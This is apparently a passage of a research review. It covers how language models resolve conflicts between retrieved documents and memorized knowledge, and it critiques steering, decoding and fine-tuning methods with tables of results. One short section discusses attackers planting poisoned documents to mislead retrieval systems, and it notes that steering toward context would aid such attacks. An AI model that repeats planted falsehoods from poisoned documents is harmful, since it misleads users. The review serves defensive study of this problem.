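Exact match exaggerates CAD's losses, since it also fails right answers that run on. AdaCAD does little damage except with Llama-3-8B.

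The opinion prompt and training on swapped passages each lowered Llama 2's score on ordinary questions by 13 or 14 points. Beyond that, there is less evidence about prompts and fine-tuning.

### When always-on steering helps

These losses matter because they apply to every question without a conflict, while the gains apply only to the questions where the model would have ignored a correct document. Suppose for now that all documents are true. Let $c$ be the share of questions with a conflict, $i$ the share of those conflicts in which the unsteered model answers from memory, $G$ the share of those answers that steering corrects, and $L$ the loss on questions without a conflict. Then

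$$\text{net gain} = c\,i\,G - (1-c)\,L, \qquad c^{*} = \frac{L}{iG + L}$$

where $c^{*}$ is the share of conflicts at which steering breaks even.

In the SpARE study, the unsteered Gemma-2-9B gave the memorized answer to 26.3% of NQ-Swap questions. If it answered 1,000 questions, 300 of which had a document that conflicted with its memorized knowledge, it would therefore give the memorized answer to about 79 of the 300. At the rates that Zhang and colleagues measured, SpARE would correct 54 of those answers but make 162 correct answers wrong among the other 700 questions, a net loss of 108 correct answers. KPI would correct 62 and make 6 wrong, a net gain of 56.

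| Model | Test | Break-even share of conflicts, SpARE | Break-even share of conflicts, KPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | NQ-Swap | 39% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | NQ-Swap | 56% | 4% |
| Llama-3-8B | MacNoise | 62% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-9B | MacNoise | 38% | 24% |

The estimate combines two studies with different scoring rules. It also assumes that steering doesn't change the answers to conflict questions where the model already followed the document or gave some third answer. SpARE did correct some third answers, and using its whole measured gain of 28 points for Gemma on NQ-Swap lowers the break-even share from 56% to 45%. Either way, SpARE improves overall accuracy only if conflicts are very common, and KPI's smaller loss matters more than its larger gain.

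Zhao and colleagues suggest steering only when a detector finds a conflict, which would change the result. If a detector caught 90% of conflicts and raised a false alarm on 10% of the other questions, SpARE would correct about 49 answers in the Gemma example and spoil about 16, a net gain of 33. These error rates are only illustrative, but by this calculation a fairly ordinary detector could help more than a better edit.

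### Why stronger faithfulness repeats more falsehoods

All these methods push the model toward whatever the document says. A true update and a planted falsehood both raise the probability of a new answer, and a method that amplifies this increase amplifies it in both cases. Jiang and colleagues measured the effect by varying the weight given to the document on questions where the model knew the fact and the passage was false. Llama-3-8B answered correctly 92% of the time with no weight on the document, 18% at three-quarters weight, 4.5% with ordinary decoding, and 0.75% when the document's influence was amplified further. Given a passage that named Lyon as the capital of France, ordinary decoding and every context-favouring decoder answered Lyon.

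Some reported improvements come from models repeating a document's false claims more often. Lou and colleagues report that their vector raised scores on RGB, a test with retrieved passages, from 62% to 82% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 71% to 88% for Gemma-2-9B. RGB's 100 questions come with passages that support a fake answer, and the official judge gives credit for that answer. The gains are a clear success for faithfulness to the passages, but they also mean that the steered Gemma gave the fake answer to 17 more of the 100 questions.

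Attackers may also plant documents in real systems to mislead the model. *RAGuard* (2026), which proposes a defence against such attacks, reports that a handful of poisoned documents can mislead large models with high success rates. Nobody appears to have published a test of steering on poisoned documents. The swapped-answer results suggest that steering toward the document would help the attacker, and that steering toward memory might help defend against attacks on facts the model knows.

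### How well models judge documents on their own

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, tested whether models can tell correct documents from incorrect ones. They wrote 1,294 questions on drug doses, news, dates, sports records, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers in the documents, for example multiplying doses by factors from 0.1 to 10 and replacing names with variants that ranged from subtle to comical. The table shows the results in percent, grouped by which source was right.

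| Model | Wrong document, right memory: followed document | Wrong document, right memory: kept memory | Right document, wrong memory: followed document | Right document, wrong memory: kept memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
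| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

A model that always followed the document would average 50% over the two halves. Claude Opus averaged 74.3%, while Llama-3 and GPT-3.5 were close to 50%. All six models are now old, so the table is better evidence of how judgement varies between models than of how current systems perform.

The models kept their memorized answers much more often when the document was wrong, which counts against always-on steering. If right and wrong documents are equally common among the conflicts, 89% of the documents that GPT-4o rejects in favour of memory are wrong. Even if nine in ten are right, 47% of those it rejects are wrong, so steering that overcame this resistance would do almost as much harm as good. Nobody has steered these models, and these percentages would probably be lower for plausible falsehoods, because some of the false values were absurd enough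 to be easy to reject. Still, the Gemma example above assumed that every rejected document was true, and in real use many would not be.

Wu and colleagues found that models adopted a document's value less often the further it was from their own answer and the more confident they were in that answer. For example, the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It kept that answer when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, but it accepted both the correct 30 mg and 45 mg, an overdose that a reader might believe.

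Adding four related documents to each question made GPT-4o and Claude Opus less likely to repeat the false value, but it also lowered overall accuracy and produced more answers that matched neither source.

### Decoders that can favour either source

Two groups have built decoders that can favour either the document or memory. Jiang and colleagues' decoder, Adaptive Regime Routing (ARR), checks whether the most likely next token has a higher probability with the document or without it. If the probability is higher with the document, ARR amplifies the document's influence. Otherwise, it moves back toward memory. The size of the move depends on how much the two predictions differ. The table gives exact-match scores on TriState-Bench with ordinary decoding and with ARR.

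| Model | Right document, wrong memory | Wrong document, right memory | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 59.5 → 75.0 | 4.5 → 33.3 | 64.8 → 76.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.3 → 88.0 | 5.3 → 22.5 | 82.8 → 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.5 → 85.8 | 1.0 → 15.8 | 86.0 → 88.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.5 → 84.3 | 1.8 → 17.0 | 93.8 → 93.8 |

Jiang and colleagues say ARR improves resistance to wrong documents without sacrificing accuracy in the other two cases. That is roughly true, although three of the four models lose 2 to 4 points when the document is right and memory is wrong. Four hundred questions are too few to be sure these losses are real. The gain on wrong documents is much larger, but ARR still misses most of the answers the models know. With no weight on the document, Llama-3-8B gave the true answer 92% of the time, Qwen 74% and Mistral 72%, while ARR recovers 33%, 16% and 23%.

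Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, a different group from the one behind PH3, let the user decide how far to trust the document. In strict mode, the prompt tells the model to answer only from the document. In truth mode, it warns that the document may be misleading and asks for the factually correct answer. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding (IGD), makes three kinds of prediction: $p_{\text{user}}$ from the full prompt, $p_{\text{ctx}}$ from the most relevant snippet of the document, and $p_{\text{mem}}$ from three prompts that omit the document. It then works in two stages:

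1. IGD outputs the memorized answer directly if the answers without the document mostly agree, the memory prediction favours that answer over the document's by a factor of at least three per token, and the full prompt doesn't favour the document's answer.
2. Otherwise it adjusts each token:

$$p_{\text{final}} \;\propto\; p_{\text{user}}\left(\frac{p_{\text{ctx}}}{p_{\text{mem}}}\right)^{\lambda}$$

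A positive $\lambda$ favours the document and a negative one favours memory. IGD keeps $\lambda$ near zero while the document and memory predictions are similar. When they differ, the sign of $\lambda$ depends on the mode and the confidence of each prediction. In truth mode, the token moves toward the document only if the document prediction's confidence score is at least 2.3 times the memory prediction's. In strict mode, the token moves toward memory only if the memory prediction's score is nine times the document prediction's. IGD then shrinks the adjustment if the snippet doesn't support the document's answer or if the three closed-book answers disagree.

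Jin and colleagues tested five models on six sets of 500 questions. Three of the sets pair each question with a false document. On those sets, IGD in truth mode raised the share of true answers by up to 65.4 percentage points compared with ordinary decoding on the same prompt. They report that IGD also preserved or improved document-following in strict mode.

The tests also favour a method that relies on memory. In the three test sets with a conflict, the document is always wrong. The other three use ordinary reading and trivia questions with correct passages. None of the six isolates the case retrieval is meant to fix, where a true document contradicts a confident but outdated memory. Suppose a user asks an older model in truth mode who runs Starbucks, with the passage about Brian Niccol in the prompt. All three closed-book answers could agree on Laxman Narasimhan. The first stage would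 then output the old name unless the full prompt already favoured Niccol. So IGD could keep the old answer on the questions where the model was already ignoring the update.

### Should the model judge its documents?

Zhang and colleagues assume that a model should follow retrieved evidence, while Zhao and colleagues argue that it should be able to fall back on memory when it encounters misinformation.

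A good case can be made for having the model follow the document and leaving the retrieval system to check whether it is true. For a contract or a company's refund policy, the document settles the question, whatever the model has memorized. A retrieval system can also check things that the text alone may not show, such as who published a page and when. Its errors are easier to fix too, because an engineer can find and remove a false document but can't easily find out why a model rejected a true one. And people use retrieval mainly for facts that the model is likely to have wrong.

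One reason to let the model judge documents is that searches sometimes return bad pages. Wu and colleagues cite Google's AI summaries, which told people to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because the search had returned satirical or mistaken pages. A model that has learned the correct answer shouldn't repeat such errors. In *ClashEval*, Claude Opus gave the true answer to 58.5% of the questions with a wrong document, while a model that always followed the document would have got none right. But it also failed to use the document on 9.9% of the questions where the document was right.

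Whether a model should judge documents or always obey them depends on how often the documents are wrong. For Claude Opus, judging beats perfect obedience if more than about 14% of the conflicting documents are wrong. The threshold is 23% for GPT-4o and 50% for Llama-3-8B. With a carefully maintained set of documents, obedience is probably the better policy for all three. With open web search, a model with good judgement could do better by using it, while a small model like Llama-3-8B should usually follow the document. Most of the steering results come from models of about that size, so aiming for obedience is reasonable in that work.

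IGD's two modes seem right when the user knows what they want. But truth mode still needs a signal for which source is correct, because an instruction to find the truth doesn't provide one.

### What could show which source is right

Jiang and colleagues compared four signals for telling whether the document or the model's memory is right. Whether the most likely token changes when the document is added was barely better than chance, because it changes in both cases. The distance between the predictions with and without the document did somewhat better. The most accurate signals were whether the document makes the model more certain, measured either by entropy or by the probability of the top token. But a fluent false passage can also make a model more certain, which may be why ARR still answers most questions wrongly when the document is false.

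*RAGuard* measures each document's influence instead. It generates an answer from all the retrieved documents, then another with each document removed in turn, which takes six runs for five documents. A document whose removal changes the answer is suspect, but it could also be the only one that contains the right answer. If an attacker plants two copies of the same falsehood, removing one may not change the answer.

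All these signals depend on the model's own predictions, which can't show that a fact has changed since training. A model that learned that Narasimhan runs Starbucks may be just as confident of it a year after he left. Telling an outdated memory from a correct one requires information from outside the model, such as the document's date, its publisher, or agreement between independent sources. Zhao and colleagues also suggest using a second model as a critic, but a critic trained on the same old text would make the same mistake.

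The model's knowledge of which kinds of facts change could still be useful. Companies replace their chief executives every few years, while countries rarely move their capitals. A decoder could therefore give more weight to a recent document about a chief executive than to one that claims a new capital for France. Neither ARR nor IGD uses the document's date or the kind of fact it reports. Testing this approach would require true updates and planted falsehoods about both kinds of fact, with a realistic date on every document.

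## Tests on retrieved documents, long histories and code

Nearly all the results so far come from tests with one altered passage and a short answer. A search system returns several passages, some of them irrelevant, and they may contradict one another as well as the model's memory. A chat assistant may need something the user mentioned weeks ago, and a coding assistant may have to use a library that changed after the model was trained. Four studies have tested conditions closer to these. Three of them steer activations, and most of the gains they report are small.

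### One direction on seven other benchmarks

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou and colleagues tested the direction they had built from swapped answers on seven benchmarks of other kinds. They added it at the same layer and didn't rebuild it for any benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the prompt contains | What counts as correct | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Up to three passages that support a false answer | The false answer | 100 |
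| CRAG | Snippets of web pages, some stale, irrelevant or contradictory | The true answer | 500 |
| LoCoMo | The latest sessions of a long conversation | Agreement with the reference answer | 500 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | An earlier conversation and a later message related to it | A reply consistent with the earlier conversation | 401 |
| LongMemEval | Dated chats between a user and an assistant | The right answer, according to an automatic judge | 500 |
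| IFEval | A request with rules about format, length or wording | Obeying every rule | 500 |
| FollowBench | A request with several constraints | Satisfying the constraints, averaged over six categories | 500 |

The next table gives each model's score before and after steering.

| Benchmark | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
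| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

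Every score rises. The average gain is 12 points on RGB, 8 on LoCoMo-Plus, and between 1 and 3 on the other five.

RGB is the benchmark most similar to the data used to find the direction, because both reward the model for repeating a planted falsehood. One RGB item contains the false statement that Dominic Thiem won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2013. The unsteered model answered Andy Murray, which is true but scores nothing, and the steered model answered Thiem. Every RGB question contains such a conflict, so the main way to fail is to answer from memory, which is the behavior the direction acts on. Steering reduced Llama's error from 38 points to 18.

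A model can fail on CRAG in many more ways. The snippets may not contain the answer, or the model may pick an outdated one or have to combine several. One question asks which of two films came out first, which requires finding and comparing two dates. Relying more on the text doesn't help a model find the right part of it. Steering cut Llama's error rate by about 2 points from 76%, or roughly ten questions out of 500. A control vector built from random splits of the data gained 1.0 point.

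Scores on the conversation benchmarks also combine several kinds of failure. For LoCoMo, Lou and colleagues kept only the most recent sessions that fit into 12,000 characters. Some questions may therefore be about sessions missing from the prompt, which could explain why no model scores above 13.2%.

LoCoMo-Plus gives better evidence that the direction does more than choose between two answers. In one item, the earlier conversation is about identity theft and the later message mentions shredding receipts. The unsteered model replied with a general remark, while the steered one brought up the identity theft. No memorized fact competes with the text here, and the unsteered model had just not used the earlier conversation. Qwen's gain of 17 points on this benchmark is the largest outside RGB, and it fits the earlier finding that vectors of this kind partly represent whether there is text to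 use.

Lou and colleagues also ran three rival methods on all seven benchmarks. JuICE, which rescales chosen attention heads, lowered the score in 23 of 28 cases. CK-PLUG, which adjusts next-token probabilities, scored higher than the direction on LongMemEval for Llama (46.8 against 45.4) and Qwen (44.1 against 43.8), although the published table marks the direction as best for both models.

Gains of 1 or 2 points need more careful reporting than Lou and colleagues give them. It again isn't clear how they chose the steering strength, because they evaluated all strengths on each benchmark's sample, and their worked examples use strengths from 0.5 to 2. These examples use positive strengths to make the model follow the text, but the method section defines positive strengths as steering toward memory. An appendix gives Llama's gain on IFEval as 3.0 points, but the scores in the main results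 differ by 1.4.

### ProbeRAG: prune, probe, then train attention

If many failures on retrieved text come from irrelevant material, removing that material first may help. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B answered 71% of questions correctly when given a clean passage. Adding passages that were close to the subject but didn't bear on the question reduced this to 59%, almost as low as the 56% it scored when facts in the passage were replaced to contradict its memory. The irrelevant text also made conflicting and agreeing text harder to tell apart in the model's activations, so a probe has more trouble detecting conflicts in noisy passages.

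Their system, ProbeRAG, which Gao and colleagues published in July 2026, deals with both problems in three stages:

1. **Pruning.** GPT-4o splits the supplied text into single statements. A small embedding model turns the question and each statement into vectors, and the system keeps the statements whose vectors are most similar to the question's.
2. **Probing.** The answering model reads each remaining statement. A small classifier takes the resulting hidden state and predicts whether the statement contradicts the model's memory. The system puts a pair of markers around each statement that the classifier flags.
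3. **Attention.** Fine-tuning teaches the model to attend more to the marked statements.

The third stage changes the weights, so ProbeRAG is a fine-tuning method with a conflict detector in front of it. Its training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

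$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $P$ is the set of pairs where $j$ lies in a marked statement and $i$ is at or after $j$. If $P$ has two pairs, with attention of 0.1 and 0.3, the attention loss is 0.8, and raising both weights by 0.2 lowers it to 0.6. As Gao and colleagues increased $\lambda$, attention to the marked statements kept rising, but accuracy peaked at $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 0.3 and then fell. The model also has to attend to the question and the rest of the evidence.

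The table gives exact-match scores for Llama-3.1-8B. This version of SQuAD also contains planted conflicts. CANOE trains the model on synthetic questions by reinforcement learning.

| Method | FaithEval | ConFiQA, single-hop | ConFiQA, one false fact in a chain | ConFiQA, several false facts | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 53.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 22.5 | 46.0 |
| Opinion and instruction prompt | 15.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 | 57.3 | 47.7 |
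| CAD | 42.7 | 38.1 | 31.3 | 11.4 | 41.8 |
| COIECD | 41.3 | 60.1 | 43.3 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
| AdaCAD | 47.7 | 48.1 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 51.2 |
| Context-DPO | 53.7 | 76.7 | 66.9 | 67.7 | 45.8 |
| CANOE | 56.3 | 77.7 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 49.7 |
| ProbeRAG | 64.4 | 91.7 | 87.0 | 87.7 | 53.3 |

ProbeRAG has the best score in every column. With Qwen3-8B it also leads on every test except SQuAD, where AdaCAD scores 67.4% and ProbeRAG 55.7%. Some of the baselines look weak. On all five tests, Context-DPO scores within 0.3 points of the unmodified Qwen3-8B, which suggests that its training had hardly any effect.

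The two untrained baselines at the top of the table gave unexpected results. The opinion prompt more than doubled the score on several false facts but cut FaithEval from 53.1% to 15.1%, perhaps because its wording leads to answers in a form that exact match rejects. On all three parts of ConFiQA, CAD scored about 10 points below the unmodified model, while COIECD scored slightly or clearly above it, depending on the part, although CAD had seemed likely to do better. So CAD's large gains on swapped answers don't carry over even to another test built from false facts, at least in this set-up.

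Gao and colleagues also removed one stage of ProbeRAG at a time. On ConFiQA questions with several false facts, Llama scored 79.3% without the conflict probe and 87.7% with it, so most of the 65-point gain over the unmodified model doesn't depend on detecting conflicts. The trained baselines learned from ConFiQA's own training questions, and if ProbeRAG did too, familiarity with the format probably accounts for much of its lead over the untrained methods. On FaithEval, the harder test of transfer, the full system gains 11 points, but removing any one stage lowers the score to between 47.6% and 50.9%, below the unmodified model.

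The probe transfers fairly well to other datasets. Gao and colleagues trained it on MQuAKE, where the Llama version reached 97% accuracy, and it reached 87% on FaithEval, 88% on ConFiQA and 82% on SQuAD. More accurate probes also led to better answers. On FaithEval, Llama's F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, was 60.3 with a probe that guessed at random, 65.7 with one that was 56% accurate, and 74.4 with the standard one.

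Each question in these tests comes with its passage, so none of them involves a live search. In use, ProbeRAG would need GPT-4o to split every retrieved text into statements, and then a pass through the answering model for every remaining statement. Replacing GPT-4o with Llama-3-8B removed the need for an outside service but lowered Llama's FaithEval score by 5 points. Like the other methods that favour the document, ProbeRAG would boost a false statement as much as a true update.

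### Code that relies on withdrawn functions

A model that learned an old version of a programming library may call functions that no longer exist. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied this conflict in Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Each model first solved standard Python exercises, and the researchers picked out the functions and operators in its solutions. They then repeated each exercise with a one-sentence notice that Python had removed one of those functions or operators. Another version of the notice offered a replacement that worked identically and had the same name with "new_" in front.

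These notices stand in for documentation, but they are much simpler than real documentation, which runs to many pages. They are also somewhat implausible, because no release of Python is likely to remove a basic operator.

A program counted as following the notice if it avoided the removed item and used any replacement the notice offered. The table shows the percentage of programs that followed the notice.

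| Notice | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 5.1 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| Operator removed | 5.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |
| Function replaced | 1.9 | 9.4 | 25.7 |

The largest model followed the notice that a function had been removed more often than the smaller models did, but it still mostly wrote the code it would have written without the notice. The study found the opposite pattern on factual questions. Given a false sentence about a country's capital, the 1B model adopted the false answer 48% of the time and the 8B model less than 1%. Small models may follow the notice less often because they can't find another way to solve the exercise.

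Programs that followed the notice also didn't always work. Bae and colleagues changed the removed functions so that calling them caused an error, then ran the tests. Of the 8B model's programs that avoided a removed function, 81% passed. Of those that switched to the replacement, only 55% passed, although switching only required changing the name. Another 14% of its programs in that condition used both the old and new names.

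The researchers then trained a linear probe on the activations at the first token of the response to separate conflicting cases from ordinary ones. When trained and tested on code, the probe was at least 99% accurate from the middle layers on. However, the notices follow a few fixed templates, so the probe may only be detecting their wording.

Transfer from factual questions to code was much less reliable. In the 8B model, a probe trained on questions about capitals and Olympic winners scored 80.65% on code at layer 20, 73% at layer 21, 63% at layer 19, and near 50%, which is chance, at almost every other layer. In the 3B model, the best layer scored 60% and layer 23 scored 28%. On a balanced test, a probe that scores 28% separates the two groups about as well as one that scores 72%, but with the labels reversed. The 80.65% is also the best result from 32 layers, picked after seeing the test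 results, so the same probe would probably score lower on a new task.

To steer the model, Bae and colleagues took the difference between the average activations for conflicting and ordinary prompts, kept only the part along the probe's direction, and added or subtracted it at the probe's best layer. They counted a success when the model switched to the intended source on a prompt where it had not used that source without steering. The figures are percentages for the 8B model.

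| Probe trained on → steering tested on | Toward memory | Toward the notice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code → HumanEval+ exercises | 26.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Code → MBPP+ exercises | 20.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Factual questions → code | 25.0 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

The direction from factual questions worked about as well as the ones from code, but none of them had much effect. Each experiment used 100 prompts, so 9.2% toward the notice means fewer than ten programs changed, and a changed program counted even if it didn't run. On the two smaller models, the transferred direction had an overall success rate under 3%. In the abstract, Bae and colleagues present 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but their results list it as a plain success rate and include no scores for random directions.

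The edit may have been too weak, since Bae and colleagues do not describe testing different strengths. Code may also be inherently harder, because a program may not call the disputed function until dozens of tokens in, whereas a short answer begins with the disputed name.

### Documents that contradict one another

The methods so far treat the supplied text as a single source. When retrieved documents contradict each other, an instruction to follow the context doesn't determine an answer, and contrastive decoding amplifies the influence of all the documents together. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test for this situation, ContextConflict, which has 5,781 items of six kinds, with two to six documents per item on average.

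Three kinds of conflict have one right answer. In temporal conflicts, the documents describe different dates. For example, one text places the researcher Alvaro Mata at Cleveland State University in the early 2000s, while a news report dated 2038 covers his 14 years at Macquarie University. A model asked where he was in 2030 should answer Macquarie. In misinformation conflicts, some of the documents are false. In inferential conflicts, the contradiction appears only after the reader combines several statements.

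The other three kinds require a short summary that covers all the documents, which may concern two people with the same name, give opposing opinions, or describe something at different levels of detail. Yang and colleagues score these summaries by how evenly they draw on the documents. They use a separate small model to estimate how much each document raises the probability of the summary, averaged over all combinations of the other documents. They then convert these contributions into shares and compute a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, scaled from 0 (equal shares) to 100 (everything from one document). Two documents that contribute 70% and 30% give a score of 40. The metric agreed only moderately with human raters, about as well as the raters agreed with each other.

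The summaries relied heavily on whichever document came first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the first document contributed 69% in summaries about people who share a name, although those items average about three documents. Shuffling the documents lowered this only to 59%, so position matters more than content. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro also favoured early documents, so the bias isn't confined to small models.

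To counter it, Yang and colleagues ran each calibration item once with all its documents and once with each document alone. The average activation over the single-document runs is a neutral centre, and the steering direction points from the combined activation toward that centre:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} a_i, \qquad u = \frac{\bar\mu - \bar c}{\lVert \bar\mu - \bar c\rVert}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation with document $i$ alone, $c$ is the activation with all $K$ documents, and the bars mark averages over the calibration items. Suppose two documents give activations of (4, 0) and (0, 4) separately and (3, 1) together. The centre of the two separate activations is (2, 2). The combined activation lies closer to the first document's, and the direction from it to the centre is (−1, 1). Building the direction requires no labels or correct answers. Yang and colleagues built it from 20%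 of the data and tested it on the rest.

They compared it with context-aware steering, which pushes the model to rely more on the supplied text as a whole. The left three columns give accuracy in percent (higher is better), and the right three give the inequality score (lower is better). The figures for Yang and colleagues' direction come from adding it at every generated token.

| Model and steering | Inferential | Misinformation | Temporal | Same name | Level of detail | Opposing opinions |
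|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 24.8 | 27.5 | 19.5 | 41.5 | 34.4 | 36.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, context-aware | 34.2 | 31.8 | 34.7 | 35.7 | 28.7 | 33.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, toward the centre | 37.0 | 35.4 | 38.7 | 30.8 | 25.8 | 27.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 35.7 | 51.8 | 63.2 | 39.8 | 21.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, context-aware | 42.1 | 52.6 | 65.5 | 33.4 | 23.9 | 31.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, toward the centre | 45.7 | 56.0 | 64.1 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

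The direction toward the centre does better than context-aware steering in all six columns for Llama and in three for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Context-aware steering does better on GPT-OSS-20B's temporal questions, and marginally better on its summaries of opposing opinions and of different levels of detail. On level of detail, both kinds of steering make the summaries less even than they are without steering.

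Yang and colleagues discuss only the temporal exception. They suggest that temporal questions require the model to use every dated document equally, which suits a general push toward the context. But in Llama the other direction scored 4 points higher on the same questions, and the gap in GPT-OSS-20B is 1.4 points, or about 11 questions, which chance could easily produce.

For Llama, context-aware steering alone produced 77% of the accuracy gain on inferential questions, 54% on misinformation and 79% on temporal questions. Much of the improvement therefore comes from using the documents more, and a smaller part from using them evenly. The direction toward the centre may also reflect more than a correction for position, because the two sets of prompts differ in length and number of documents. A control that averages over different orders of the same documents would remove those differences.

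The study also suggests a limit for conflict detectors like ProbeRAG's. Linear probes on Llama's activations separated most kinds of conflicting documents from consistent ones well in the middle and late layers, but they stayed near chance on news articles that slant the same event differently without directly contradicting each other.

### Large models, long answers, citations and live search

Yang and colleagues steered models of up to 20 billion parameters and left models of 70 and 120 billion for later work. Lou and colleagues tested their direction on four larger models, but only on swapped answers. The strongest models clearly have room to improve, since GPT-5 answered 44% of the inferential questions and 62% of the misinformation questions correctly, but outside researchers can't steer it.

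Long answers have been tested almost as little. The summaries in ContextConflict are two or three sentences long, and Lou and colleagues capped most outputs at 200 tokens, which is probably too short for some of the texts that IFEval requests. Contrastive methods such as CoRect have improved longer summaries, but nobody appears to have steered a model while it wrote a report of several pages. That test matters because a vector applied throughout an answer can shorten it, as ContextFocus did with Llama, or make it repetitive.

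None of the four studies asked a steered model to cite its sources, though a search assistant usually has to show which page supports each claim. A model that took the right answer from one document and credited another would still succeed on every metric in this section.

CRAG comes closest to a deployed search system because its snippets come from real web pages, but the researchers fixed the snippets in advance. In a working system, engineers also tune the search step, the ranking and the prompt, and better ranking might help more than steering. To test this, researchers would need to switch steering on and off in a running system and compare the gain with the gain from spending the same effort on other parts of the system.
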